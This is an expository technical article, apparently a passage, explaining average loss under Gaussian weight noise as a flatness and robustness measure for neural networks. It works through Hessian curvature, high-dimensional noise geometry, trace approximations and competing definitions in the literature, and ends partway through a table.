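# Average loss under Gaussian weight noise as a measure of a trained model's robustness

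## Loss as a landscape over a model's parameters

Average loss under Gaussian weight noise measures how well a trained model tolerates small random changes to its parameters. Researchers add noise to all the parameters at once, measure how much the loss rises, and average the rise over many fresh samples of noise. The result is a single number for how fast the loss rises around the model, which lets people compare two models, or two ways of training the same model, without inspecting a loss surface that can't be drawn. It might also help them predict how much the model will be harmed by later changes, such as further training, rounding its parameters to save memory, or hardware failures.

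### Parameters and loss

A model's parameters, or weights, are its internal numbers. A small image classifier has tens of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. Listed in a fixed order, they form a vector θ with d entries, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Running the model on a dataset and averaging its errors gives the loss L(θ), where lower is better. Treating the loss at each point as a height gives a surface called the loss landscape. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, which corresponds to moving downhill on this surface.

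For example, suppose a straight line, a + bx, is fitted to four data points: (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 5) and (4, 9). The model has two parameters, a and b, and the loss is the average squared error. At a = 0, b = 0 the loss is 27.5. At a = 1, b = 2 it is 0.5, which is the lowest any line can reach because two of the points have the same x value, 0, but different y values.

That 0.5 is the training loss, the loss on the data used to set the parameters. Users care about the loss on data the model was not trained on. For two new points, (1, 4) and (3, 6), the line predicts 3 and 7, missing each by 1, so its held-out loss is 1. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) call the loss averaged over the whole data distribution the risk, and the risk minus the loss on the finite sample the generalization gap. Computing the risk exactly requires knowing that distribution,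 so researchers use held-out loss to estimate it.

Even zero training loss does not guarantee low loss on new data. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which neural networks reached zero training loss on images with random class labels. Because the labels had no relation to the images, no network could beat guessing on new images.

Each dataset also has its own landscape. In the example, a = 1, b = 2 is the bottom of the training landscape, but it lies on a slope in the landscape for the two new data points, where the bottom is at a = 3, b = 1. We therefore need to specify the dataset when we describe a landscape's shape.

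### Slope and curvature

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. At a = 0, b = 0 in the example, it is (−8, −23), so a slight increase in a lowers the loss at a rate of 8 per unit, and a slight increase in b lowers it at a rate of 23 per unit. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent, the basic training method, steps the opposite way. One such step, of 0.1 times the gradient, leads to a = 0.8, b = 2.3 and lowers the loss from 27.5 to 0.81.

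A minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point. If the loss is smooth, its gradient is zero at a minimum, as it is at a = 1, b = 2. A zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum, because the gradient is also zero at maxima and at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

What separates these cases, as a rule, is curvature. Write u and v for the distances of a and b from their best values. The loss is then exactly

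L = 0.5 + u² + 3uv + 5v².

The Hessian H collects the second derivatives of the loss, which are the rates at which its slopes change. Here its two rows are (2, 3) and (3, 10). The curvature is 2 along a and 10 along b. The 3 appears because the two parameters interact. Raising the line and tilting it up both increase its predictions, so doing both together raises the loss by more than the sum of the two separate increases.

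Because of that interaction, the valley's steepest and shallowest directions each change both a and b. A Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions that do not interact, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. In the example, the eigenvalues are 11 and 1. The steep direction adds 3 to b for every 1 added to a. The shallow direction adds 3 to a for every 1 subtracted from b, so the two changes partly cancel in the predictions. A step of length t along either direction raises the loss by half the eigenvalue times t², so a step of length 1 raises the loss by 5.5 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the shallow one.

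The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, which is 12 here. It is also the sum of the diagonal entries, 2 + 10, so one can compute it without finding the eigenvalues. Dividing the trace by the number of parameters gives the average curvature over all directions.

The Hessian of even a small real network is very large. In *Entropy-SGD*, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) examined a network for recognising handwritten digits with about 47,000 weights, tiny by current standards. Its Hessian has some 2.2 billion entries. About 94% of the eigenvalues were smaller than 0.0001 in size, the largest was almost 40, and a few were negative, down to −0.46. Negative eigenvalues mark directions in which the loss still falls, so the trained network was not strictly at a minimum. The curvature was concentrated in relatively few directions. Even if all the near-zero eigenvalues had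 been 0.0001, they would together have added only about 4.4 to the trace, a ninth of what the largest eigenvalue contributed.

The valleys and ridges in published pictures are cross-sections of this landscape. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* explains that, with so many dimensions, a plot can only show the loss along a line or plane that the user picks. A plane through the digit network's parameter space leaves out 46,998 other directions. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) introduced "filter normalization", which scales the slices so that plots of different networks can be compared side by side. Experiments have repeatedly found that trained solutions lie in connected basins of nearly equal loss rather than at isolated low points, so the bowl that most people imagine is probably the wrong shape. This finding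 is consistent with the many eigenvalues near zero.

### Gaussian noise in many dimensions

Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight. The disturbed model is θ + σε, where ε is a standard Gaussian vector with d entries. As Vershynin (2025) notes in *High-Dimensional Probability*, the probability density of ε depends only on the vector's length. The noise is therefore isotropic, meaning that all directions are equally likely.

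With two parameters, the draws of such noise are densest at the centre, and about 39% of them land within σ of it. With a million parameters, almost all the draws land much further than σ from the centre.

This is because the squared length of ε is the sum of d squared entries, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 1,000,000, the squared length has mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation about 1,400, so the length is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Wegner (2021) proves in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* that the mean length differs from √d by at most 1/√d and that the variance of the length is at most 2 for every d. In his simulation, 100 draws in a million dimensions had a mean length of 1000.03.

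Multiplying the noise ε by σ = 0.01 moves each weight by about a hundredth and puts nearly every disturbed model about σ√d = 10 away from the original. Wegner's version of the Gaussian Annulus Theorem says that the length of ε differs from √d by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−t²/16), for t up to √d. With t = 20, the chance that a disturbed model's distance from the original falls outside the range from 9.8 to 10.2 is less than three in a hundred billion. Weight noise therefore samples a thin shell around the original model, and practically never produces a model at distance 5.

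Draws rarely land near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2 to the power d, or about exp(0.693d). Moving from the shell where most draws land to half its radius raises the density by a factor of only exp(0.375d), which is far too little to make up for the lost volume. For a million parameters, the chance of a draw landing within half the typical distance is roughly 1 in 10 to the power 138,000.

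The noise's length of 10 is spread over a million parameters, so its component along any single direction fixed in advance, such as the steepest direction of the Hessian, has a standard deviation of only σ, or 0.01. Two independent draws are almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001), so the two disturbed models lie about 14 apart, further from each other than either is from the original. We can therefore learn a lot about typical directions from this kind of noise, but very little about any particular one.

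Whether a distance of 10 is large depends on the model. A million weights of typical size 0.05 make a vector of length 50, so the noise would move it by a fifth of its length. The distance also grows with the number of parameters. With the same σ = 0.01, the draws are about 837 away from a model with 7 billion weights. Comparing models of different sizes at the same σ therefore means comparing them at different distances.

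### Noise in the weights and noise in the inputs

In machine learning, "robustness" often means robustness to changes in the input. For example, an image classifier is robust in this sense if it still recognises a photograph after someone adds grain or alters a few pixels. Weight noise changes the model's weights instead of its inputs.

For the straight line with b = 2, moving the input x by 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.2, whatever x is. Moving the weight b by 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.4 at x = 4 and not at all at x = 0. Here, sensitivity to the inputs depends on the size of the weights, while sensitivity to the weights depends on the data. Input noise is also normally drawn separately for each example, whereas one draw of weight noise produces one new model that makes all its predictions with the same displaced weights.

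There is a bridge between the two, though a narrow one. Petzka and colleagues split a network into a part that computes features (internal descriptions of the input) and a layer of weights w that acts on them. If a matrix A changes the features φ to φ + Aφ, then

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ,

so the disturbance of the features has exactly the same effect as a disturbance wA of that layer's weights. This covers one layer and disturbances of that multiplicative form. To get from there to performance on new data they need further assumptions, among them that the correct label stays the same in a small region around each example's features. Chaudhari and colleagues are less careful in the introduction to *Entropy-SGD*, where they describe almost-flat regions as robust to disturbances of the data, the internal activations and the parameters alike. That may often be true in practice, but the identity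 above does not establish it, and a model that passes a weight-noise test may still fail on a slightly altered photograph.

### Where the interest in flatness came from

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), the usual reference, defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays approximately constant. Others use "flat" differently (Petzka and colleagues give the trace of the Hessian as the classical measure), so the word means little without a stated measure.

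Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the flatness of a minimum by the volume of a box around the trained weight vector, with a larger volume meaning a flatter minimum. The box's edges are parallel to the weight axes, and each edge is as long as it can be without changing the network's outputs by more than a small tolerance.

They wanted a large box because of the theory of minimum description length, in which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. A sender can describe a weight by starting with the interval of values it could take and repeatedly halving it, writing one bit each time to record which half holds the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. With weights confined to the range from −30 to 30, as in their experiments, this takes roughly eight or nine halvings if the network tolerates an error of 0.1 in a weight, and about fifteen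 if it tolerates only 0.001. A network in a flat region therefore has a shorter description. It is simpler in this sense, and simpler networks should be less able to memorise accidents of the training data.

The last step is the one open to dispute. An earlier conference paper by the same authors, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, states two assumptions: that minima of the training error lie close to weights that are probable given all the data, and that those probable weights do not need exact values. *Flat Minima* also concedes that if every possible target function were equally likely, no algorithm could expect to do better on new data than one that only reduces training error. The argument therefore requires that simple solutions be more likely to be right in the real world, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber think they are.

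Their experiments are small but suggest that seeking flat regions helps. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the best possible error rate was 9.27%, ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained to seek flat regions ended at most 0.25 points above it. Results for forecasting the German stock index were more mixed. In one test, the flat-seeking method averaged 43.62 on the paper's score against 43.49 for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which is practically a tie. In another, it led by 21.26 to 12.97. The method also switched off unneeded units during training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from flatness itself. Later studies used far larger networks to test whether flatness helps.

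The boxes also have a geometric weakness, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge. Their edges follow the weight axes, so a valley that runs diagonally, like the shallow direction of the fitted line, can be much larger than any such box inside it. Gaussian noise has no preferred axes. The procedure is different too. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber look for the largest disturbance that keeps the change in outputs within a fixed limit, whereas the weight-noise method measures the average rise in loss for a disturbance of fixed size.

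## Defining the gap between a model's loss and its averaged loss

Adding noise of scale σ to a model θ produces a random model, θ + σε, so its loss is random too. The averaged loss is the expected value of that loss over all possible draws of the noise:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + σε)], with ε drawn from N(0, I).

The gap is the amount by which the averaged loss exceeds the loss of the model itself:

G_σ(θ) = L_σ(θ) − L(θ).

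The straight line from the earlier example is simple enough to work out both by hand. At the best fit, noise shifts a by σε₁ and b by σε₂, which changes the loss from 0.5 to

0.5 + σ²(ε₁² + 3ε₁ε₂ + 5ε₂²).

Each squared term has mean 1 and the product ε₁ε₂ has mean 0, so the averaged loss is 0.5 + 6σ² and the gap is 6σ². With σ = 0.1, the averaged loss is 0.56 and the gap is 0.06.

### The averaged loss as a blurred landscape

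L_σ has a height at every point θ, so it is a landscape in its own right. Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, write it as a convolution,

(L ∗ K)(θ) = ∫ L(θ − τ) K(τ) dτ,

where K is the probability density of the noise σε. The integral takes the loss at every displacement τ from θ, weights it by how likely that displacement is, and adds up the results. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so it makes no difference whether τ is added or subtracted, and the integral equals the expectation above. The same operation on a photograph is a Gaussian blur.

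Averaging shrinks narrow features of the loss much more than wide ones. If the loss along some direction contains a ripple sin(kx), averaging multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, a ripple with a wavelength of 10 keeps 99.8% of its height, while one with a wavelength of 0.2 keeps 0.7%. Engineers call such a filter "low-pass", and Bisla and colleagues named the measure after it.

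The comparison to a blurred photograph is inexact because L_σ(θ) depends almost entirely on the loss in the distant shell where the noise puts the weights, while a blurred pixel depends mostly on the pixels right next to it.

### Choices the formula leaves open

The formula does not specify the dataset, the type of loss, the noise scale, the shape of the noise or how to report the result, so two people can apply it to the same model and get different numbers.

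The gap depends on the dataset, even for the fitted line. With the same fit and σ = 0.1, the gap is 0.01 over the two training points at x = 0, where noise in b has no effect, and 0.11 over the two at x = 2 and x = 4. A gap on training data and a gap on held-out data are therefore different measurements, and both appear in the literature.

Classifiers have two common types of loss. Classification error is the fraction of examples the model gets wrong. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. Suppose noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem. The cross-entropy on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the classification error does not change because the answer is still right. Classification error changes in jumps, and Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021) point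 out in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* that almost every model has a small neighbourhood in which its training error is constant. The gap in error can therefore be almost zero at a σ where the gap in cross-entropy is already substantial.

Language models add a third option, perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing among 10 equally likely tokens. If one draw of noise raises the loss from L to L + g, it multiplies the perplexity by e^g:

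e^(L + g) = e^L · e^g.

The rise in perplexity is therefore e^L(e^g − 1), which depends on the model's original loss L as well as on the gap g. A loss rise of 0.10 adds 2.1 to a perplexity of 20 but only 1.05 to a perplexity of 10. Loss and perplexity can also rank two models differently. If the loss of the model with perplexity 10 rises by 0.15 instead, its perplexity rises by 1.6, so it is more fragile than the other model by loss but less fragile by perplexity.

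This matters for interpreting *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, in which Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models (30 million parameters in the main experiments) on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, added noise of a fixed size, and reported the change in perplexity. The change grew steadily with the amount of training, even though the perplexity of the models without noise fell, which by itself would have made the change smaller. So e^g − 1, the rise as a fraction of the original perplexity, must have grown by a larger proportion than the reported change did. Their choice of units therefore understates the effect they found. A study that found a shrinking perplexity gap over the course of training would be much harder to interpret, because the fall in the original perplexity could explain the shrinkage.

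When the gap is expressed in perplexity, the result also depends on whether one averages before or after taking the exponential. Suppose two draws raise the loss by 0.1 and 1.9. The mean rise is 1.0, which corresponds to a perplexity factor of e^1.0, or about 2.7. The perplexity factors for the individual draws are 1.1 and 6.7, and their mean is 3.9. The second result is larger because averaging perplexities gives more weight to the draws that raise the loss most.

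Which of two models looks flatter can depend on the noise scale. For example, the one-parameter losses x² and x⁴ both have a minimum of zero at x = 0, where their gaps are σ² and 3σ⁴. So x⁴ is flatter when σ is below about 0.58, and x² is flatter above that. No single σ is right in general, so it helps to plot the gap as a curve, as Pittorino and colleagues do for σ from zero up to a maximum.

The standard deviation of the noise can vary between weights. Many researchers scale it to the magnitude of the weight, filter or layer, so results at the same σ, such as 0.01, are not directly comparable between scaling schemes.

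The gap can be defined as a difference or a ratio. A rise of 0.1 takes a classifier's loss from 0.01 to 0.11, a ratio of 11, and a language model's loss from 2.5 to 2.6, a ratio of 1.04. The ratio becomes useless as the training loss L(θ) approaches zero, as it does for many image classifiers, so the difference is the safer default for loss. The ratio is the safer default for perplexity, because for a single draw it equals e^g whatever the base model, and its logarithm is the rise in loss.

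### Slopes, saddles, maxima and plateaus

When the loss is linear, L(θ) = c + s·θ, the gap is zero however steep the slope, because every noise draw that raises the loss is as likely as the opposite draw, which lowers it by the same amount. The gap therefore doesn't reflect that a single step downhill would improve the model.

The saddle L(x, y) = x² − y² also has a gap of exactly zero, at every point and for every σ, because noise in x adds σ² to the loss on average and noise in y subtracts σ². Individual draws still change the loss. At the centre of the saddle, the change is σ²(ε₁² − ε₂²), which has a standard deviation of 2σ². A zero gap therefore means only that the increases and decreases in loss cancel on average.

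At a maximum, the gap is negative. For L = −x² − y², it is −2σ², because noise can only lower the loss. The gap can also be negative at a local minimum. If the minimum is a small dip at the top of a hill, noise large enough to move the model out of the dip will mostly move it to points with lower loss.

The gap is never negative if the loss is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the noisy models average to θ and the gap is therefore their mean loss minus the loss of their mean. Bisla and colleagues add an upper limit. If the loss is convex and its slope never exceeds α, the gap lies between 0 and ασ√d, because the noise moves the model by at most σ√d on average and the loss can't rise faster than α per unit of distance. Only the lower limit requires convexity, which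 the losses of neural networks lack.

People usually assume that a trained model's gap is positive. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced a popular method for training towards flat regions, assumes in its bound on the loss over new data that Gaussian noise does not lower that loss. The paper says that this should hold for the final model but need not hold everywhere. That seems reasonable, because in the digit network that Chaudhari and colleagues examined, the negative curvature left after training was slight compared with the largest positive curvature. A negative gap partway through training is not necessarily caused by a bug in the code.

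The plateau is the most serious case. If the loss is the same everywhere, the gap is zero, whether the loss is low or high. A ten-class image classifier with all its weights set to zero comes close to this. It gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image, so its cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. A little noise leaves the probabilities nearly equal, so the gap is small and the model counts as robust by that measure, even though it classifies images no better than chance.

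The fitted line has a similar problem. At a = 0, b = 0, where the loss is 27.5, the gap at σ = 0.1 is 0.06, the same as at the best fit. For any quadratic loss, the gap depends only on σ and the trace of the Hessian, so it is the same at every θ. A gap is therefore informative only alongside the loss L(θ) from which it was measured.

### Gap or averaged loss

One can report the loss L and the gap G separately or as their sum, L_σ = L + G. The sum measures how well the model performs after noise is added to its weights, and the gap measures how much of that loss the noise caused. One model can have a lower L_σ than another but a larger G.

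Springer and colleagues found that more training improved their models' perplexity without noise but made the models more sensitive to noise. At first the improvement outweighed the added sensitivity, so perplexity after noise of a given size fell. Beyond a certain amount of training it rose again, giving a U-shaped curve. The gap is smallest for the least-trained model and the perplexity without noise is lowest for the most-trained one, so neither measure alone identifies the best model under noise of that size, which is the one at the bottom of the U.

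Springer and colleagues analyse a small linear network, a product of two m × m matrices that learns to imitate a target matrix one feature at a time, in order of the features' strength. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss without noise by s². It also makes the weights larger, so each matrix amplifies noise in the other more, which raises the gap by about 2mσ²s. The averaged loss therefore falls only if s is greater than about 2mσ². With m = 100 and σ = 0.1, this threshold is about 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss without noise by 9 and raises the gap by about 6, so the averaged loss falls by about 3. For a feature of strength 1, the corresponding changes are 1 and about 2, so learning it raises the averaged loss by about 1.

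The averaged loss L_σ is also a better training target than the gap G. G is small on any plateau, so minimising it alone could leave the model on one where the loss is high. Minimising L_σ penalises high loss as well. Bisla and colleagues' training algorithm does this by averaging gradients taken at noisy copies of the weights.

Bisla and colleagues also use L_σ, without subtracting L(θ), as their measure of sharpness, and *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) repeats that definition. This measure also depends on how well the model fits the training data. That mattered little in their main comparison, because they trained 2,916 image classifiers to a training cross-entropy of about 0.01 and discarded any that didn't reach it. When every model has the same L(θ), the gap and the averaged loss differ by a constant and rank the models identically. But they later compare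 networks from three training methods after a fixed 200 passes through the data. The training losses may differ there, so a lower L_σ could come from a better fit or from a flatter loss surface around the trained weights.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) give another reason for stopping all the models at the same loss in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers to find out which measures correlate with good performance on new data. If they had stopped training after a fixed number of steps, the models that learned faster would have fitted the training data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in performance on new data. Any measure containing L(θ) would then have seemed predictive partly because it included the training loss.

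### Fixing the damage and solving for the noise

Instead of choosing σ and measuring the rise in loss, one can choose an acceptable rise c and look for the largest σ that stays within it:

σ_c(θ) = the largest σ for which G_σ(θ) ≤ c.

A larger σ_c means a flatter region. For the fitted line and c = 0.1, solving 6σ² = 0.1 gives σ_c ≈ 0.13. This inverted form more closely resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes. It also avoids picking a σ so small that it barely affects any model, or so large that it ruins all of them.

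Bisla and colleagues find such a σ by bisection for one of the rival measures they test. They start with a lower and an upper limit for σ, average the loss over several noisy models at the midpoint, and subtract the original loss to get the gap. If the gap is below 0.1, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit, and if it is above, the new upper limit. They repeat this until the gap is close enough to 0.1. The procedure works reliably if the gap grows steadily with σ. If the gap goes up, down and up again, several values of σ can give the same gap, and bisection may stop at one that is not the largest.

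Jiang and colleagues limit the averaged training error itself, rather than the rise in error. They find the largest σ that keeps this error at or below 0.1 and report 1/σ², so a higher number means a sharper model. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) still states the measure in that form. Under this limit, a classifier that starts with 1% error can rise by 9 percentage points, while one that starts with 8% can rise by only 2. The difference is small when all the models fit the training data almost perfectly, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' study. The fitted line, however, could not meet a limit of 0.1 on its averaged loss, because its loss is 0.5 even without noise.

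Inverting still requires an arbitrary choice, but of c instead of σ. For the losses x² and x⁴, a limit of c = 0.1 gives σ_c of 0.32 and 0.43, so x⁴ is flatter. With c = 1, the values are 1 and 0.76, so x² is flatter.

### The versions in print

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) calls the gap "expected sharpness", to distinguish it from worst-case sharpness. The gap is one of two terms in a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about the average error of randomly perturbed models on new data. The other term measures how far the distribution of those models is from one chosen before training.

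Pittorino and colleagues call their version "local energy" and define it as

δE(w, σ) = E[E_train(w + σz ⊙ w)] − E_train(w),

where w is the vector of weights, z is standard Gaussian noise, E_train is the training classification error, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each weight thus receives noise in proportion to its own size, and a weight of zero receives none. They contrast it with local entropy, which measures how much of the surrounding volume has low error instead of the average error there. They trace local energy to Jiang and colleagues and say that the earlier study used a single arbitrary σ, which is a slightly odd description of a measure that solves for σ.

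Springer and colleagues call this gap "sensitivity" and use two versions of it. In their appendix, they define Δ(θ, λ) = E[L(θ + λε) − L(θ)] with equal noise on every weight, which is G_σ with λ in place of σ. In their experiments, they instead scale the noise to the size each layer's weights had before training, and they measure perplexity.

| Source | Noise | Type of loss | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
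| Jiang and colleagues | equal on all weights; also a version scaled to weight size | training classification error | 1/σ² at the largest σ within the limit |
| Pittorino and colleagues | proportional to each weight | training classification error | gap, as a curve over σ |
| Bisla and colleagues | equal on all weights, after rescaling the network | training cross-entropy | averaged loss at σ = 0.01 |
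| Springer and colleagues, appendix | equal on all weights | any loss | gap |
| Springer and colleagues, experiments | scaled to each layer's initial weights | perplexity on held-out web text | difference in perplexity |

Newer work has not settled on one of these definitions. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) multiplies each weight by 1 + σε and averages the classification error. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) perturb a language model's parameters during a trial run of 100 training steps and measure the change in loss, which they call "landscape flatness". They use it as one of 24 inputs to a program that predicts how well fine-tuning will turn out.

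The versions can give very different results for the same model, such as a classifier with all its weights at zero. Noise proportional to the weights leaves this classifier unchanged, so its local energy is exactly zero, the value for a perfectly flat model. Its averaged loss, as Bisla and colleagues define it, is about 2.30, which would make it far sharper than a well-trained network whose loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11 under noise. Under the limit that Jiang and colleagues use, the measure has no value for this classifier, because it gets at least nine images in ten wrong even without noise.

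## What the gap says about curvature

For small noise, the gap is approximately half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian:

G_σ(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) Tr H.

This formula is exact for the fitted line, whose Hessian has trace 12 and whose gap is 6σ². Because of the formula, people often treat the gap and the trace as interchangeable, which is safe when the noise is small enough. At larger noise scales, the gap can be much larger or smaller than the value the formula gives.

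### Deriving the formula

Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. For a noisy model, the polynomial begins

L(θ + σε) = L(θ) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε + …,

where g is the gradient and εᵀHε is shorthand for the sum of H_ij ε_i ε_j over all pairs of weights i and j.

The gap is the average of everything after L(θ). The linear term g·ε averages to zero, because each ε_i has mean 0. In the quadratic term, a product ε_i ε_j of two different entries also averages to zero, because the entries are independent, while each square ε_i² averages to 1. Only the diagonal of the Hessian is left:

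E[εᵀHε] = H_11 + H_22 + … + H_dd = Tr H.

Multiplying by σ²/2 gives the formula. None of these steps requires θ to be a minimum, and *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines the gap at arbitrary weights. Where the gradient is nonzero, the linear term still changes the loss in each draw. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) warns that this term can strongly affect training with noise, even though its average is zero.

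If the loss is quadratic, the polynomial stops after the second-order term, so the formula is exact for every σ. Springer and colleagues state this as a proposition. (Their printed proof subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, a slip that does not affect the result.)

The derivation also works for noise that differs between weights or is correlated across them. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the gap is approximately ½ Tr(HΣ), as Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) show in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*. For equal, independent noise, Σ = σ²I and this reduces to the first formula. If the noise is instead independent with standard deviation σ|w_i| for each weight w_i, the formula multiplies each curvature H_ii by w_i², so large weights count for more. For the fitted line, with a = 1 and b = 2, this changes the gap from 6σ² to 21σ².

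The off-diagonal 3 in that line's Hessian affects the gap only if the noise in a and the noise in b are correlated. With equal variances σ² and a correlation of −0.8, the gap falls to 3.6σ², because more of the noise is along the valley's shallow direction and less along the steep one.

### An example with 10,010 parameters

Suppose a model with 10,010 parameters is at the minimum of a quadratic loss. Ten eigenvalues of its Hessian are 100, and the other 10,000 are 0.1. The trace is 10 × 100 + 10,000 × 0.1 = 2,000, so noise with σ = 0.01 gives a gap of

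(0.01²/2) × 2,000 = 0.1.

Each steep direction contributes 0.005 to the gap, and each nearly flat direction contributes 0.000005. There are a thousand times as many nearly flat directions, so each group contributes 0.05 in total. Half the gap therefore comes from nearly flat directions, which an analysis of only the largest eigenvalues would leave out.

The gap cannot show how the curvature is distributed. A model with 20 eigenvalues of 100 and the rest zero would have the same gap as the original example, and so would a model with all 10,010 eigenvalues at about 0.2. These models respond very differently to a step in their worst direction. In the original example, a step of about length 1, the length of a typical noise vector, raises the loss by 50 along a steep direction, while noise raises it by 0.1 on average.

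In real networks, the share of the gap that comes from steep directions depends on how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. In the digit network that Chaudhari and colleagues studied, the near-zero eigenvalues added little to the trace. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) looks for power laws, in which the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^p. Among 10,000 such eigenvalues, the largest hundred contribute about 9% of the trace if p = 0.5, 53% if p = 1, and 99% if p = 2. A modest difference in p therefore determines whether the gap comes mostly from a few steep directions or from thousands of slightly curved ones.

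This is hard to check directly because the Hessian of a large model is too big to store. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* uses the Lanczos method, which requires only the products of the Hessian with a series of vectors. The method returns a short list of weighted values that together approximate the whole set of eigenvalues. Among the smallest eigenvalues, one value gives only the average of a large block, but that is enough to estimate the trace.

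Model size complicates comparisons too. Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2024), in *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, divide the trace by the number of parameters d, because larger models would otherwise tend to look sharper simply for having more parameters. This corresponds to comparing models at equal distance instead of equal σ. Writing r = σ√d for the typical length of the noise turns the formula into

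G ≈ (r²/2) (Tr H / d).

If a model has twice as many parameters and the same average curvature, its gap doubles at a given σ but does not change at a given r.

### Cancellation in the trace

A trace can be small because there is little curvature or because positive and negative curvatures cancel, as at the saddle x² − y². Ahn and colleagues give a two-parameter example, the loss (xy − 1)², which can be read as the squared error of a tiny network that multiplies its two weights, x and y, and should output 1. Every point with xy = 1 is a minimum. The trace is 2x² + 2y², which is smallest at x = y = 0, but that point is a saddle with a loss of 1 and eigenvalues 2 and −2. For this reason, Ahn and colleagues look for low traces only among the minima of the loss.

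Large trained models can also have substantial negative curvature. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and finds some extremely large negative ones. It interprets them as a sign that the model has not memorised the text, since its loss there could still fall steeply. The estimate uses 10 steps of the Lanczos method and text that may differ from the training data, and the paper calls the plot only indicative. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that all the eigenvalues summed in a language model's trace are positive.

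Some analyses also leave out part of the Hessian. The two-weight network has output f = xy, and the Hessian of its loss (f − 1)² is the sum of two parts. The first, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, comes from the slopes of f. The second comes from the curvature of f, multiplied by the error f − 1. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the whole Hessian at a minimum, where the error is zero, while the second part is the whole Hessian at x = y = 0. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* describes a 1995 argument that one can drop the second part when analysing training with noise, because it vanishes at the global minimum. The paper argues that this is wrong for modern networks. Measuring the gap with actual noise includes both parts, because the measurement uses the full loss.

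### The next term

The trace formula leaves out the higher-order terms of the Taylor polynomial. The third-order term averages to zero, like the first, because it contains an odd number of noise entries. The fourth-order term is

(σ⁴/24) × the sum of L_ijkl ε_i ε_j ε_k ε_l,

where L_ijkl is a fourth derivative of the loss. Its average is non-zero only where the four indices form pairs. There are three ways to pair them, and 3/24 = 1/8, so

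G_σ(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) ΔL + (σ⁴/8) Δ²L.

The Laplacian, Δ, adds up the second derivatives with respect to each parameter, so ΔL is the trace and Δ²L is the Laplacian of the trace. Δ²L is positive if the trace tends to be larger around the model than at the model. For the two-weight network, the trace 2x² + 2y² has a Laplacian of 8, so the gap at any minimum is σ²(x² + y²) + σ⁴. This formula is exact because the loss is a polynomial of degree four.

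How small σ must be for the trace formula to work depends on the number of parameters. Consider the loss ‖θ‖²/2 + ‖θ‖⁴, where ‖θ‖ is the distance from the minimum. At the minimum, the gap is

σ²d/2 + σ⁴d(d + 2).

With one parameter and σ = 0.01, the second term is 0.06% of the first, so the trace formula is almost exact. With a million parameters and the same σ, the first term is 50 and the second is about 10,000. The noise in each weight is the same, but the noisy model is about 10 from the minimum rather than about 0.01. So for this loss, "small noise" means a small total distance from the minimum. If the loss were a sum of separate terms, one for each parameter, the number of parameters would not matter.

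### Where the formula fails

Four one-parameter losses, each with a minimum at x = 0, show the main ways the trace formula can fail.

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | σ | Trace formula | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| \|x\| | none | 0.5 | none | 0.40 |
| 1 − cos(10x) | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
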